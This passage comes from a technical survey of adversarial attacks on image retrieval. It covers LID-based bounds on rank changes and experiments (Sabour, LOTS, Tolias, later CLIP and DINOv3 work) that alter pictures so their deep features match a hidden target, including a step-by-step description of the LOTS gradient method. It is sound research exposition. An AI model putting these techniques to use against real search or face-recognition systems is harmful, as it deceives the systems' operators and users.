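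The upper limit of one half means that the theorem applies only when $\ell$ exceeds $2\log_2(2k)$, which is about 15 for the hundredth neighbour and 22 for the thousandth. At a lower LID, the first two balls are too small to overlap and the proof fails. The query may still succeed, but the theorem gives no figure.

"By expectation" is also weaker than it may sound. If the points fall independently and the average number closer than the target is exactly one, there is still a 63% chance that at least one is closer. A 2017 conference version under the same title, by Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, also states the result in expectation.

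For the 2016 report, Amsaleg and colleagues tested the formula on artificial Gaussian data, for which the LID equals the number of dimensions. They used 10,000 to a billion points and up to 1,000 dimensions. They moved 100 queries towards their thousandth neighbours and recorded the smallest fraction of the distance that worked. This fraction fell as the LID rose and as the collection grew. In low and moderate dimensions most queries needed less than the theorem's threshold, but at around 100 dimensions the average query began to need more.

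Tests on real vectors gave similar results. Among 10,000 queries to a billion SIFT descriptors, only 22 needed a larger change than the formula predicts. But SIFT descriptors have a low to moderate LID, and the theorem does not justify the formula for many such neighbourhoods. Features from deep networks had a higher LID, and for these the theoretical curve ran through the middle of the measurements. Amsaleg and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the collections, which were only 1.28 million pictures from ImageNet and 50,000 from CIFAR-10.

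This explanation shows why the theorem is difficult to apply. As the LID rises, the threshold tends to zero, but the number of points needed for it to be valid also rises. A designer who knows that an index of ten million pictures has an LID of 100 cannot simply put 100 into the formula.

The theorem also assumes that the rank $k$ stays fixed as the collection grows, so it describes a change of order among close neighbours. When an attacker turns a flower query into a tower query, the tower starts much farther away, perhaps at rank 50 million in a collection of 100 million pictures. The condition on $\ell$ would then require an LID above 53, and a distance that takes in half the collection is no longer "very close to the point", as the definition of the LID requires.

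### How much movement is usually enough

Furon derives the full probability distribution for the easier case, in which a stored picture moves towards a fixed query. If the picture is at rank $k_x$, at distance $x$ from the query, and has to reach rank $k_t$, it must get as close to the query as the picture currently at that rank, which is at distance $t$. The shortest path is a straight line towards the query, so the smallest fraction of the distance $x$ that the picture must cover is $\delta = 1 - t/x$.

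Only the ratio $t/x$ is random, and a short argument gives its distribution. There are $k_x - 1$ stored vectors closer than $x$. If the distances are independent draws from $F$, the values of $F$ at these distances, divided by $F(x)$, are spread uniformly between 0 and 1. The $k_t$-th smallest of $k_x - 1$ uniform random numbers has a standard distribution, called the beta distribution with parameters $k_t$ and $k_x - k_t$. Close to the query, $F(t)/F(x)$ equals $(t/x)^\ell$. Solving for the ratio gives

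$$\delta = 1 - B^{1/\ell}, \qquad B \sim \mathrm{Beta}(k_t,\ k_x-k_t) .$$

Furon proves that the smallest sufficient fraction converges to this distribution as the collection grows. When the picture must reach rank 1, the median is $1-\bigl(1-2^{-1/(k_x-1)}\bigr)^{1/\ell}$. The table gives values for a move from rank 100 to rank 1, alongside the 2016 threshold for a moving query.

| LID | Stored picture moves: median fraction | Stored picture moves: enough in 90% of cases | Query moves: enough by expectation |
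|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.75 | no result |
| 20 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 30 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 60 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.16 |

The values in the last column are higher partly because they come from a sufficient condition, while the other columns give the smallest fraction that works. The last column also concerns a different ranking, so the difference does not measure how much more change is needed to move the query.

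Furon's result contradicts a theorem in the 2020 paper on one point. As Furon reports it, Amsaleg and colleagues claimed that an attacker is sure to succeed with any fraction slightly above $1-(k_t/k_x)^{1/\ell}$. For rank 100 to rank 1 at an LID of 30, this threshold is 0.14. At exactly that fraction, the moved picture comes first only if none of 99 uniform random numbers falls below 0.01. The probability of this is $0.99^{99}$, or about 37%, at every LID. At an LID of 30, the attacker has to raise the fraction from 0.14 to 0.20 for a 90% chance of success.

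The objection affects how reliable a given movement is, but not the main trend. For a large LID, both results give a fraction of roughly $\ln(k_x/k_t)/\ell$. The LID therefore has more influence than the starting rank, which enters only through its logarithm. The distribution also narrows as the LID rises, so an attacker can better predict the required movement in a crowded neighbourhood.

The same formula applies when a query moves towards a fixed target, provided that the ranked list is the target's and $\ell$ describes the target's neighbourhood. It does not apply to the target's rank in the query's own list.

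When a picture moves away from a query, for example to escape a copyright filter, the required fraction becomes $B^{-1/\ell}-1$, with the two ranks exchanged in the beta distribution. The median movement needed to push a picture from first place to hundredth is 18% of the starting distance at an LID of 30 and 170% at an LID of 5.

### Distances in six real collections

Furon checked the distribution against six collections. Two contain ImageNet and CIFAR pictures, each described by 2,048 features from a deep network. The other four hold a billion vectors each: BigANN contains SIFT descriptors, DEEP contains 96-number features of web pictures, and MSTuring and MSSPACEV contain Microsoft's encodings of material from web search. For each of at least 10,000 queries per collection, Furon found the nearest 100 or 1,000 neighbours by exhaustive search, estimated the LID and calculated the fraction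 from the distances. He altered no pictures, so the experiment tests the geometry of the vectors rather than an attack.

The LID was often above 30 for ImageNet and CIFAR but often below 5 for DEEP and the two web-search collections, so high LID is not a general property of deep features. By Furon's formula, an attacker in a neighbourhood with an LID of 5 would have to cover most of the distance to rise from rank 100 to first place. However, Furon found that the Hill estimator is inaccurate for LIDs below about 10, so the lowest values are uncertain.

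To compare queries with different LIDs, Furon rescaled every measurement to an LID of 10. The distributions then matched the prediction closely in most tests, even for collections whose vectors contain only whole numbers, which violates the assumption that distances are continuous. ImageNet and CIFAR were off by about 0.03. He attributes this to their small size, because the exact formula for a finite collection still gives such an offset at a million points.

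The fit was poor for moves from rank 100 to rank 1 in DEEP, MSTuring and MSSPACEV, where many more queries than predicted required a fraction close to 1. Furon suggests that these queries have near-duplicates or other true matches in the collection, much closer than everything else. An attacker could then learn little from the rest of the list about how close the first picture is. The fit was good again for moves to rank 10, which would make sense if each of these queries had fewer than ten such matches. Furon could not confirm the explanation by inspecting the matches, but it is plausible for a billion pictures collected from the web.

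If he is right, near-duplicates make it harder for a planted picture to rank first. The planted picture has to be closer to the query than an actual copy is, and no average over the neighbourhood predicts that distance.

### From feature distance to pixels

A network has a Lipschitz constant $C$ if, for any two pictures $a$ and $b$,

$$\|f(a)-f(b)\| \le C\,\|a-b\| .$$

In other words, no pixel change of length 1 can move the features by more than $C$. Let $D_0$ be the distance between the moving vector and its destination before the attack. To cover a fraction $\delta$ of it, the vector has to move by $\delta D_0$. Putting this into the inequality gives a minimum for the perturbation:

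$$\|r\| \ge \frac{\delta\, D_0}{C} .$$

Furon writes this bound as $\delta/C$ in his discussion, but his $\delta$ is a fraction, not a distance, so the bound must also include the starting distance $D_0$. Without it, the bound would be the same whether the two pictures' vectors were nearly identical or very different.

In a hypothetical example with a fraction of 0.15, a starting distance of 1.2 and a Lipschitz constant of 10, the perturbation must have a length of at least 0.018. An attacker could reach that length by changing about 21 pixel values by one level out of 255, in a picture that has hundreds of thousands of values, so a bound like this rules out almost no perturbations.

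The bound is weak because $C$ describes the most sensitive direction of the most sensitive picture. In the three-pixel example from the previous section, the largest singular value is 2, so $C$ is 2. The target lies 0.28 away, so the bound on the perturbation needed to reach it is 0.14. The actual solution has length 2.00, about 14 times the bound, because half of the gap lies along a feature that hardly changes when the pixels do.

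The true value of $C$ is also hard to find for a deep network. Multiplying the constants of the separate layers gives a valid value, but it may be much too large, because the direction that one layer stretches most need not be the one that the next layer stretches most. Using a larger $C$ lowers the bound further. Designers can try to keep $C$ small during training, which raises the lower bound on the change an attacker must make.

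Moving straight towards the target in feature space also does not necessarily require the smallest pixel change. If the attacker in the three-pixel example only has to come within 0.20 of the target, the straight route raises both features by 0.059, which takes a pixel change of 0.59, nearly all of it in the second pixel. Raising only the strong feature by 0.2 ends at the same distance from the target but takes a pixel change of 0.10. This second route moves the features more than twice as far (0.20 instead of 0.083) with about a sixth of the pixel change.

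The fractions in the table are therefore the least that the feature vector must move, and an attacker who minimises distortion may well move it farther.

### Vectors that belong to no picture

An attack can fail even when the required movement is small, because the extractor may not be able to produce the vector at the end of that movement. The target image produces the target vector, but the theorems use points partway along the line between two vectors, and the extractor may not map any image to such a point.

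If the system scales its vectors to length 1, no picture's vector can exactly match a point between two others on a straight line, because the line runs inside the sphere. For a moving query, this doesn't affect the ranking, since stretching the interior point to length 1 multiplies its inner product with every stored vector by the same positive number. A picture with the stretched vector must still exist.

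A stored picture that moves towards a query has to move slightly farther if it stays on the sphere. If it starts at distance 1 from the query and has to reach distance 0.85, the straight route is 0.15 long, while the corresponding point on the sphere is 0.17 from the start.

File formats restrict the choice further. There are finitely many 8-bit pictures of a given size but infinitely many possible feature vectors, so most vectors have no exact 8-bit picture. But a rank change rarely needs an exact vector, only one close enough to the destination, and the number of possible pictures is enormous. Experiments are needed to find out whether one of them also looks like the carrier, and Furon refers to experiments for this.

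### Does high dimension explain the vulnerability?

In the 2016 report, Amsaleg and colleagues conjectured that their trend would hold for deep networks in general. But in a search system, the LID, which describes how stored feature vectors crowd together, is different from a picture's input dimension, which is its number of pixel values. A large picture can have a feature vector in a neighbourhood with a low LID.

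In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) varied the input dimension while keeping the content fixed. They resized three image collections to squares of 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. One collection shows vegetable seeds, another shows food, and the third, ResynthDB, contains AI-generated pictures that a network must attribute to one of ten generators. They trained 192 classifiers, some with defences, and attacked them with repeated gradient steps until the label changed.

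For each network, the mean squared error needed to change the label of 90% of the pictures was recorded. When the most robust networks at each size are compared, this error fell by a factor of about 6 for food pictures and more than 20 for AI-generated pictures as picture size increased from 64 to 400 pixels. The larger pictures therefore needed a smaller change per pixel.

The larger pictures needed a smaller perturbation per pixel but a larger one in total. The Euclidean length of a perturbation is the square root of the product of the number of values and the mean squared error, and a picture of 400 by 400 pixels has 39 times as many values as one of 64 by 64. By this measure, the required perturbation grew by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7. Simply enlarging the same pattern would leave the mean squared error unchanged and multiply the length by 6.25, so the larger pictures were easier to attack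 than enlargement alone would make them.

Several theories had predicted an effect of this kind from concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional space. In a high-dimensional cube, nearly every point lies close to any region that fills a fixed share of the volume. If each class of pictures is spread smoothly through the cube, most pictures must lie near a region where the classifier gives another answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption and found that it fails badly. Each class occupied a tiny part of the cube, and that part shrank at least exponentially as the number of values grew. With their measurements, the theoretical bound gave a minimum probability below zero, which is uninformative. Even so, the pictures became easier to attack, as the theory predicts.

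The results for the image encoder CLIP make the role of input dimension harder to interpret. CLIP receives every picture at 224 by 224 pixels, whatever its original size, so the number of values entering the network was the same in all tests. Yet without defences, the error needed to fool the classifier built on it fell as the pictures got larger, by a factor of 6.5 for food and 26 for the AI-generated pictures. The finer detail in larger pictures, the resizing, or fitting a new classifier at each size may have contributed.

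Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also compared attacks that aim for a specific label with attacks that accept any wrong label. For the vegetable seeds, aiming for a specific label required 3.8 times the mean squared error at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. For the AI-generated pictures, the ratio was 3.5 at the smallest size, 3.9 at the largest, and lower at the sizes in between. They prove that the difference should vanish in high dimensions, but the proof assumes that classes are smoothly spread and that every label fills a fixed minimum share of the cube. The pictures whose vectors lie close to a target vector may not fill such a share, so the result does not apply to local inversion.

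Another explanation lies in the network itself. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019) proves that, for many standard designs before training, the sum of the absolute values of the loss gradient with respect to the pixels grows as the square root of the input dimension. It also reports that a dependence on dimension persists after training. This sum determines how much the loss can rise when every pixel may change by the same small amount.

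If the gradient is spread evenly over the pixels, going from 64 to 400 pixels a side does not alter the Euclidean length of the smallest change needed, but it cuts the mean squared error by a factor of 39. The 2026 study measured smaller reductions, by factors of about 6 to just over 20. The comparison is rough because the networks in that study had been trained and many had defences.

*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) tests the effect of dimension by confining the perturbation to a subspace, so it can use only some of the independent directions in pixel space. On 10,000 ImageNet pictures, attacks became harder as the subspace covered a smaller share of the dimensions. With very few dimensions, they were hard even when large perturbations were allowed.

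The linear approximation in the previous section predicts this. Projecting each row of the Jacobian onto a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions leaves about a tenth of the row's length, so the attacker needs a perturbation about ten times as long to move the features by the same amount. More pixels give the attacker more directions to combine, whatever the LID of the collection.

All of these experiments concern how pixel changes affect a classifier's output. They neither confirm nor refute the LID results, which concern distances between stored vectors. A direct test would keep the extractor and image size fixed, choose queries from neighbourhoods with different LIDs, and measure how much each query's pixels must change to bring a given neighbour to first place.

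## Experiments that copied one image's features onto another

In *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016) searched for small changes to an image that would give it another image's feature vector, and they usually came close. Earlier attacks had changed the label a classifier gives an image, which is easier because a huge range of vectors get the same label. Sabour and colleagues posted their first version in November 2015, more than three years before Tolias and colleagues applied the idea to image search.

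### A search within ten levels of every pixel

For a carrier $x_c$ and a target image $x_t$, which Sabour and colleagues call the source and the guide, they solve

$$\min_x\ \|f_k(x)-f_k(x_t)\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \|x-x_c\|_\infty<\delta .$$

Here $f_k$ is the output of the network's layer $k$, and the constraint keeps the change in every colour value below $\delta$. They usually set $\delta$ to 10 levels out of 255 and optimised with L-BFGS-B. The loss does not penalise distortion.

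Most of the experiments used CaffeNet, a photograph classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. FC7, the layer just before the class scores, outputs 4,096 numbers. For this layer, Sabour and colleagues combined 20 carriers with targets from ImageNet to make more than 20,000 pairs.

The experiments measured success as the distance between the altered picture's vector and the target vector, divided by the distance between the carrier's vector and the target vector. At FC7 this ratio averaged 0.32 when the limit $\delta$ was 5, 0.12 when it was 10, and 0.05 when it was 25. Even with the tightest limit, the ratio stayed above 0.8 for 0.1% of pairs. The altered pictures' vectors also ended up far from the carriers' vectors. At a limit of 10, only 8% were closer to the carrier's vector than the average distance between two pictures of the carrier's class.

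The labels changed too, although the loss does not include labels. For 100 random pairs, CaffeNet gave 95 of the altered pictures the target's label and none the carrier's. The share given the target's label was 97% to 100% on the other networks, which included AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG CNN-S and versions of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes.

The main experiment used only 20 carriers in its 20,000 pairs, so it tested the variety of targets far more thoroughly than the variety of carriers. When the carriers were small pictures or handwritten digits, Sabour and colleagues sometimes had to relax the limit until traces of the target became visible. The search also often failed at FC7 on a CaffeNet further trained to recognise photographic styles.

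### Do the copied vectors look ordinary?

An altered picture's vector can be close to the target's and still lie in a region where no photograph's vector lies. Sabour and colleagues first checked for this by comparing neighbours. For 100 pairs per network, with $\delta$ set to 10 and at most 500 iterations, they listed the three nearest neighbours of the altered picture and of the target, excluding the target from the altered picture's list.

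| Network and layer | All three neighbours the same | At least two the same |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet, FC7 | 71% | 95% |
| AlexNet, FC7 | 72% | 97% |
| VGG CNN-S, FC7 | 84% | 100% |
| GoogLeNet, final pooling layer | 87% | 100% |
| AlexNet trained on scenes, FC7 | 91% | 100% |

This comes close to a search test, because it compares what each vector would retrieve. It also uses the query-centric ranking, which is the harder of the two in the theory. On CaffeNet, the remaining 12% of the distance changed at least one of the first three results in 29% of cases.

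Sabour and colleagues next tested how crowded the feature space is around each vector. They averaged the vector's distance to its three nearest neighbours and ranked that average against those of all the training pictures in its class. On CaffeNet, the altered picture and the target typically differed by 6 percentile points in this ranking, but by 65 in the worst case.

Sabour and colleagues ran two further tests based on the shape of the target's neighbourhood. In the first, they took the target's 20 nearest neighbours, fitted a Gaussian distribution to 15 of them and centred it on the target. They then compared the likelihood of the altered picture's vector under this distribution with that of the five neighbours left out and of the neighbours ranked 41st to 50th. The second test relies on the fact that a cluster's members all lie in roughly the same direction from a point far outside it,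 but in many directions from a point inside. For each of the 15 neighbours, they took the cosine of the angle between its direction from the target and its direction from the altered picture's vector, then averaged the 15 cosines. By both measures, the altered pictures' vectors looked like ordinary members of the neighbourhood.

These two tests add less than they seem to, because both measure everything relative to the target, and a vector that nearly coincides with it has to score well. The comparison with an older attack is more informative. When Sabour and colleagues optimised images only to change the label, the resulting vectors fitted poorly among the vectors around their nearest neighbour. Matching features therefore gives a more natural-looking vector than changing a label, and someone inspecting the vector alone would have little reason to suspect it.

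### Early layers resist and late layers give way

An attacker can copy a layer's output more completely the deeper the layer is in the network. One measure of this is how many active units (non-zero numbers in a layer's output) the carrier and the altered picture share. Of the units active for either picture, 78% were active for both at the first convolutional layer, 60% at the third, 33% at the fifth and 12% at FC7. For pictures altered only to change their label, the figure at FC7 was still 39%.

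Sabour and colleagues also reconstructed pictures from features at several depths, using Mahendran and Vedaldi's method. Reconstructions from early layers resembled the carrier, and those from late layers resembled the target. When they optimised the match at the third convolutional layer instead of a later one, the reconstruction from that layer was a mixture of the two.

The number of features explains part of this. CaffeNet's input has 154,587 values. Matching FC7 imposes only 4,096 equations on them, while matching the second convolutional layer, Conv2, imposes 186,624, generally more than the pixels can satisfy. But the next stage, Norm2, has only 43,264 features and was no easier to match than Conv2. The third convolutional layer has 64,896 features, 50% more than Norm2, yet the search got closer to matching it. Sabour and colleagues conclude that the number of features has no simple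 relation to how close the search gets.

The researchers also tested the linear approximation behind the formula for the shortest perturbation. They replaced the network with its Jacobian at the carrier, solved the same problem under the same limits, and measured where the real network placed the result. At FC7, these images never got closer to the target features than 80% of the starting distance, whereas the full search reached 12% with $\delta$ at 10. A single Jacobian therefore approximates the network poorly even in this small neighbourhood. The result also counts against a popular explanation that adversarial images exist because networks are too linear.

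### The same attack on networks that had learned nothing

If training causes the vulnerability, an untrained network should not have it. Sabour and colleagues repeated the search on CaffeNet with ordinary random weights and with orthonormal random weights, where a layer's weight vectors are at right angles to each other and equally long. The table gives the average share of the distance that remained.

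| Layer | Trained, δ = 10 | Random orthonormal, δ = 10 | Ordinary random, δ = 10 | Trained, δ = 25 | Ordinary random, δ = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Norm2 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| FC7 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

The orthonormal network was as easy to attack as the trained one at FC7, but harder at Conv2. Sabour and colleagues describe the Conv2 difference as at most 10%, though their figures show gaps of up to 0.14.

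So a network does not need training to have a near match close to a carrier, and Sabour and colleagues suggest that the architecture may be responsible. The weights still matter. When $\delta$ was 10, ordinary random weights left twice as much of the distance at FC7 as orthonormal ones did. This fits the earlier analysis of singular values, since a layer with orthonormal weights stretches all the directions it responds to equally, so none of them is especially hard for the attacker to change. The CaffeNet retrained on photographic styles also suggests that the weights matter, because the search often failed there even though the layers up to FC7 had the same design.

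The ratio also gives only the share of the distance that remains, not how far apart the two vectors were to begin with, and an untrained network hasn't learned to place a flower and a tower far apart. The experiment shows that depth and layer design are enough to produce the effect, but it doesn't rule out that training contributes too.

### Small steps until the system accepts the match

Rozsa, Günther and Boult (2016), in *LOTS about Attacking Deep Features*, thought L-BFGS took too much computation for practical use and replaced it with plain gradient steps. They called their method layerwise origin-target synthesis (LOTS).

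1. Compute the gradient of half the squared distance between the current features and the target vector.
2. Divide the gradient by its largest absolute entry, so that the most influential colour value will change by exactly one level out of 255.
3. Subtract the result from the picture and clip to the range from 0 to 255.
4. Round a copy of the picture to whole levels and test whether the system accepts it as a match. If it does, stop, and otherwise continue from the unrounded picture.

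If three colour values have gradients of 8, −4 and 1, the first falls by one level, the second rises by half a level and the third falls by an eighth of a level. Rounding after each step would erase the third change, but the unrounded picture keeps it, so eight such steps add up to a full level. The picture that passes the test consists of whole levels, so saving it in an uncompressed 8-bit file doesn't change it.

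Rozsa and colleagues attacked face recognition with VGG Face, a network trained on photographs of 2,622 people. They made a template for each person by averaging the FC7 features of up to 50 photographs. The system accepts a new photograph as that person if its features lie within a threshold distance of the template. To set the threshold, they made more than 341 million comparisons between other photographs and the templates of the wrong people, and chose the distance at which the system wrongly accepted one comparison in a thousand. The thresholds were 630.46 for Euclidean distance and 0.1544 for cosine distance (one minus the cosine similarity).

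Rozsa and colleagues used photographs of twelve celebrities as carriers, six of people in the dataset and six of outsiders, and tried to make each pass as every other person in the dataset within 500 steps. Every attempt on the two distance-based systems succeeded. In a comparison test where the network itself named the person, 98.3% to 98.4% of attempts succeeded. Each carrier failed to match 41 to 45 people there, mostly the same ones each time. The distance-based systems also required less visible changes. With cosine distance, the average similarity to the carrier was between 0.989 and 0.996 for the six outsiders, where 1 means identical after alignment.

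Rozsa and colleagues conclude that systems comparing deep features are easier to attack than the classifier that produced the features. This conclusion depends a good deal on the threshold. A cosine distance of 0.1544 allows an angle of 32 degrees, so two vectors of length 1 could be 0.56 apart and still match. At a false acceptance rate of one in a thousand, an unaltered photograph would match two or three of the other 2,621 templates by accident. A 100% success rate therefore means that every altered picture came within a fairly loose threshold of its template, but not that the template would come first in a ranked list.

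A later experiment shows that the attacker's choice of target vector matters. *Adversarial Robustness* (Rozsa, Günther and Boult, 2017) applied the same steps to GoogLeNet with an added layer called Openmax, which compares a picture's class scores with the average scores of each class and can label the picture "unknown". Openmax was harder to fool than the standard output layer when the attacker aimed for an artificial vector that was high for one class and low for all the others. It lost this advantage when the attacker aimed for the class averages that Openmax uses.

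### A limit on the change or a limit on the distance

Sabour and colleagues limit how much each pixel may change and measure how close the feature vector gets to the target, while Rozsa and colleagues set how close the vector must get and measure how much the image has changed when it gets there. Neither method finds the smallest perturbation for a given feature distance, but together they show that small changes to many photographs can bring their features close to another image's, and that finding those changes doesn't require a sophisticated optimiser.

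LOTS is poorly suited to making an exact copy because it rescales every gradient so that the largest change per step is always one level, however close the vector already is to the target. Near the target the steps can overshoot, which does no harm when the attacker only has to get within a threshold. L-BFGS-B adapts its steps and can settle closer. Rozsa and colleagues compared recognition systems, not optimisers, so their results do not show how much closer L-BFGS-B would get.

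In both cases the attacker also worked on the picture at the network's own input size and matched the network's unprocessed output features. A search engine would resize the picture first, and many would pool and whiten the features afterwards. GoogLeNet's final layer pools features, and the attack worked well there. VGG Face's designers normally add a trained projection after FC7, which Rozsa and colleagues could not attack because its weights weren't public. They expected LOTS to work there too, perhaps with more visible changes. The collection of 2,622 templates is also small compared with an index of 100 million pictures, where many more vectors lie near any target.

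### Vision transformers and the old results

The basic experiment also works on newer extractors. In *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) used plain gradient descent on CLIP and on ImageBind, a model that places pictures, text and other kinds of data in one vector space. They report that, with unnoticeable changes, they could make any picture they tried match any other. *Intriguing Differences Between Zero-Shot and Systematic Evaluations of Vision-Language Transformer Models* (2024) reports the same for ImageBind, whose accuracy on the altered pictures was 0%. Pictures of parachutes altered to match a fish or a church kept their new class after random noise was added.

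Shams, Islam and colleagues (2025) give more detailed measurements in *Are Vision Transformer Representations Semantically Meaningful?*, though for medical networks rather than CLIP or DINO. They combined gradient steps with a per-pixel limit, much as Sabour and colleagues had. On photographs of retinas, the altered picture's vector had an average cosine similarity of 0.84 with the target's vector and 0.34 with the unaltered picture's. In a second retina collection, the figures were 0.77 and 0.37. The pixels changed by roughly 2 levels out of 255.

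This match is looser than the one on CaffeNet. If the two vectors had started at right angles, a similarity of 0.84 would leave 40% of the original distance between them, and a larger share if they had started closer together. Shams and colleagues nevertheless describe the match as close in all cases. Only about 75% of the altered pictures received the target's true label, which they attribute to the classifier's own errors. This explanation is convincing for the first collection, where the classifier labels just 81% of unaltered pictures correctly, so even perfect copies would score about 81%. In the second collection, it labels 87% of unaltered pictures correctly but gave only about 73% of altered pictures the target's label, so the incomplete match probably matters there as well.

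*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) tested DINOv3, a model trained on images without labels or captions. The method uses no gradients. It starts from a white canvas, changes one random colour value at a time, and keeps the change if the similarity to the target rises. After 50,000 attempts, the canvas looks like a white page with a few coloured dots. The targets were 1,000 class averages, each taken over 50 photographs, and the intended target ranked first for 85.8% of the canvases. On OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, with short captions as targets, the figure was 94.1%.

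| Experiment | Extractor | Change to the picture | Closeness to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabour and colleagues | CaffeNet, FC7 | under 10 levels per colour value | 12% of the starting distance remained |
| Rozsa and colleagues | VGG Face, FC7 | similarity to the carrier 0.989 to 0.996 | cosine similarity above 0.846 in every attempt |
| Shams and colleagues | MIL-VT, a medical transformer | about 2 levels on average | cosine similarity 0.84 and 0.77 on average |
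| Gupta and colleagues | DINOv3 | 0.6% of values on a white canvas | cosine similarity 0.54 on average |

The DINOv3 canvases rank first with a much lower similarity than the others because any single picture is far from a class average. Even real photographs of the class reached only 0.58. Ranking first among 1,000 such averages therefore requires a much weaker match than copying a particular photograph's vector. Gupta and colleagues also found that the method works best from plain canvases, so its success is weak evidence of how easily a photograph of a flower could be altered to match a tower's vector in DINOv3.

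Other networks may also fail to recognise the target in a picture altered to copy its features. Sabour and colleagues found that other networks misclassified 54% of their altered pictures on average, but usually not as the target. Yang and Zhou (2026), in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, moved pictures towards text descriptions in CLIP and five related encoders, then used a separately trained classifier to score how strongly the described object registered. With changes of at most 4 levels, the object's score rose by less than 0.4 on average for every encoder. Blending the picture equally with a real photograph of the object raised the score by more than 5.

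## Experiments on image search with full knowledge of the network

The feature-copying experiments measured how close one vector came to another. A search engine uses the vector to rank images, so a concealed query must also retrieve the pictures that the hidden target would have retrieved. Tolias and colleagues tested this with a picture of a flower as the carrier. When they knew the extractor and its settings, the altered flowers scored as well as the real queries. Most other attacks on image search are only meant to spoil the results, which is easier.

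### Three losses for a concealed query

Before pooling, a convolutional extractor produces a grid of responses, which Tolias and colleagues call the activation tensor. An attacker can copy the target's pooled vector, its whole activation tensor, or something in between, and Tolias and colleagues wrote a loss for each option.

The global-vector loss is one minus the cosine similarity between the altered picture's vector and the target vector, $1 - f(x)^\top z_t$. The tensor loss compares the two grids number by number. If $T(x)$ is the grid for picture $x$, with $w \times h$ positions and $d$ channels, the loss is the mean squared difference:

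$$\ell_{\text{tens}}(x) = \frac{\|T(x)-T(x_t)\|^2}{w\,h\,d} .$$

The histogram loss ignores positions. For each channel $i$, a histogram $u_i(x)$ records how many positions respond at each strength, and the loss averages the differences over the channels:

$$\ell_{\text{hist}}(x) = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^{d}\|u_i(x)-u_i(x_t)\| .$$

A plain count of the responses in each bin changes only in jumps, when a response crosses from one bin to the next, so it has no useful gradient. Tolias and colleagues therefore let every response add to all 21 bins, with a weight that falls smoothly with the response's distance from the bin's centre.

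The next table shows the difference for one channel and a grid of four positions, with invented responses.

| Picture | Responses at the four positions | Maximum | Mean | Generalised mean, *p* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 0.9, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Peak in another corner | 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Even responses | 0.57, 0.57, 0.57, 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

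The picture with its peak in another corner has the same histogram as the target, so its histogram loss is zero and every pooling method in the table gives the same value for both. Its tensor loss is 0.32. The picture with even responses matches the target only if the system uses generalised-mean pooling.

An exact copy of the grid gives the strongest guarantee, because it produces the same vector under any pooling, including methods that pool separate regions of the picture, and the same deep local descriptors, which some systems use for re-ranking. It is also the hardest to make, because it places the most conditions on the pixels. AlexNet's last convolutional layer has 256 channels, so matching the pooled vector imposes 256 conditions, matching the histograms imposes 5,376, and matching the grid imposes 256 at every position.

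### How the altered flowers scored

Tolias and colleagues took 240 targets from four benchmarks. They used the first 50 queries from Holidays, which contains holiday photographs, and the first 50 from Copydays, which contains edited copies of photographs. They used all 70 queries from each of ROxford and RParis, which contain landmarks in Oxford and Paris. For these landmark queries, the target was the part of the photograph that shows the building. They cropped the flower to the shape of each target.

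The extractors were AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG16, three convolutional networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. Tolias and colleagues removed the classification layers and pooled the output of the remaining layers. They then used the Adam optimizer to adjust the flower image's pixels, running 100 iterations with the global-vector and histogram losses and 1,000 with the tensor loss, which converged much more slowly. On a single graphics processor, one query with the global-vector loss took an average of 1.9 seconds for AlexNet and 3.9 seconds for ResNet18.

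In the fully matched test, the attack and the search both used AlexNet with generalised-mean pooling and the same settings. The 70 real queries of RParis scored 41.3 mAP. The table shows how the altered flower images compared.

| Loss | Iterations | Change in mAP | Average cosine similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global vector | 100 | −0.0 | 1.000 |
| Histogram | 100 | −0.2 | 0.997 |
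| Tensor | 1,000 | −0.1 | 0.998 |

With the global-vector loss, the altered flowers showed no loss in mAP at one decimal place. The ranked lists may still differ. A similarity that rounds to 1.000 can be as low as 0.9995, which corresponds to a distance of about 0.03 between the vectors. At that distance, two stored pictures are certain to keep their order only if their scores under the target differ by more than about 0.06. An unchanged mAP doesn't prove that the lists are identical, because irrelevant pictures can swap places among themselves without affecting mAP.

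The other benchmarks gave similar results. When Tolias and colleagues optimised the global vector on ResNet18 for several image sizes and tested at the original size, the altered flowers scored between 0.3 and 0.7 points below the real queries. With the histogram loss on AlexNet, the results ranged from 1.2 points below the real queries to 0.2 above. A slightly different ranking can happen to place the relevant pictures a little higher, so a gain does not mean that the flower was a better query than the real picture.

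These search systems were weak. *Universal Perturbation Attack Against Image Retrieval* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2018) reports an mAP of 51.9 on RParis for AlexNet after further training on landmark photographs, and 74.1 for the larger ResNet101. A low mAP does not count against the attack, because a concealed query reproduces whatever the engine would have returned, including its mistakes. But the experiments do not show whether an extractor trained for search is harder to match.

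The choice of carrier is a more serious limitation. Tolias and colleagues varied the target 240 times but used the same photograph of a flower as the carrier unless they stated otherwise. Their averages are therefore good evidence of how many targets that one photograph can be made to match, but weak evidence of how many other photographs would work as carriers.

### A perfect solution that the search did not reach

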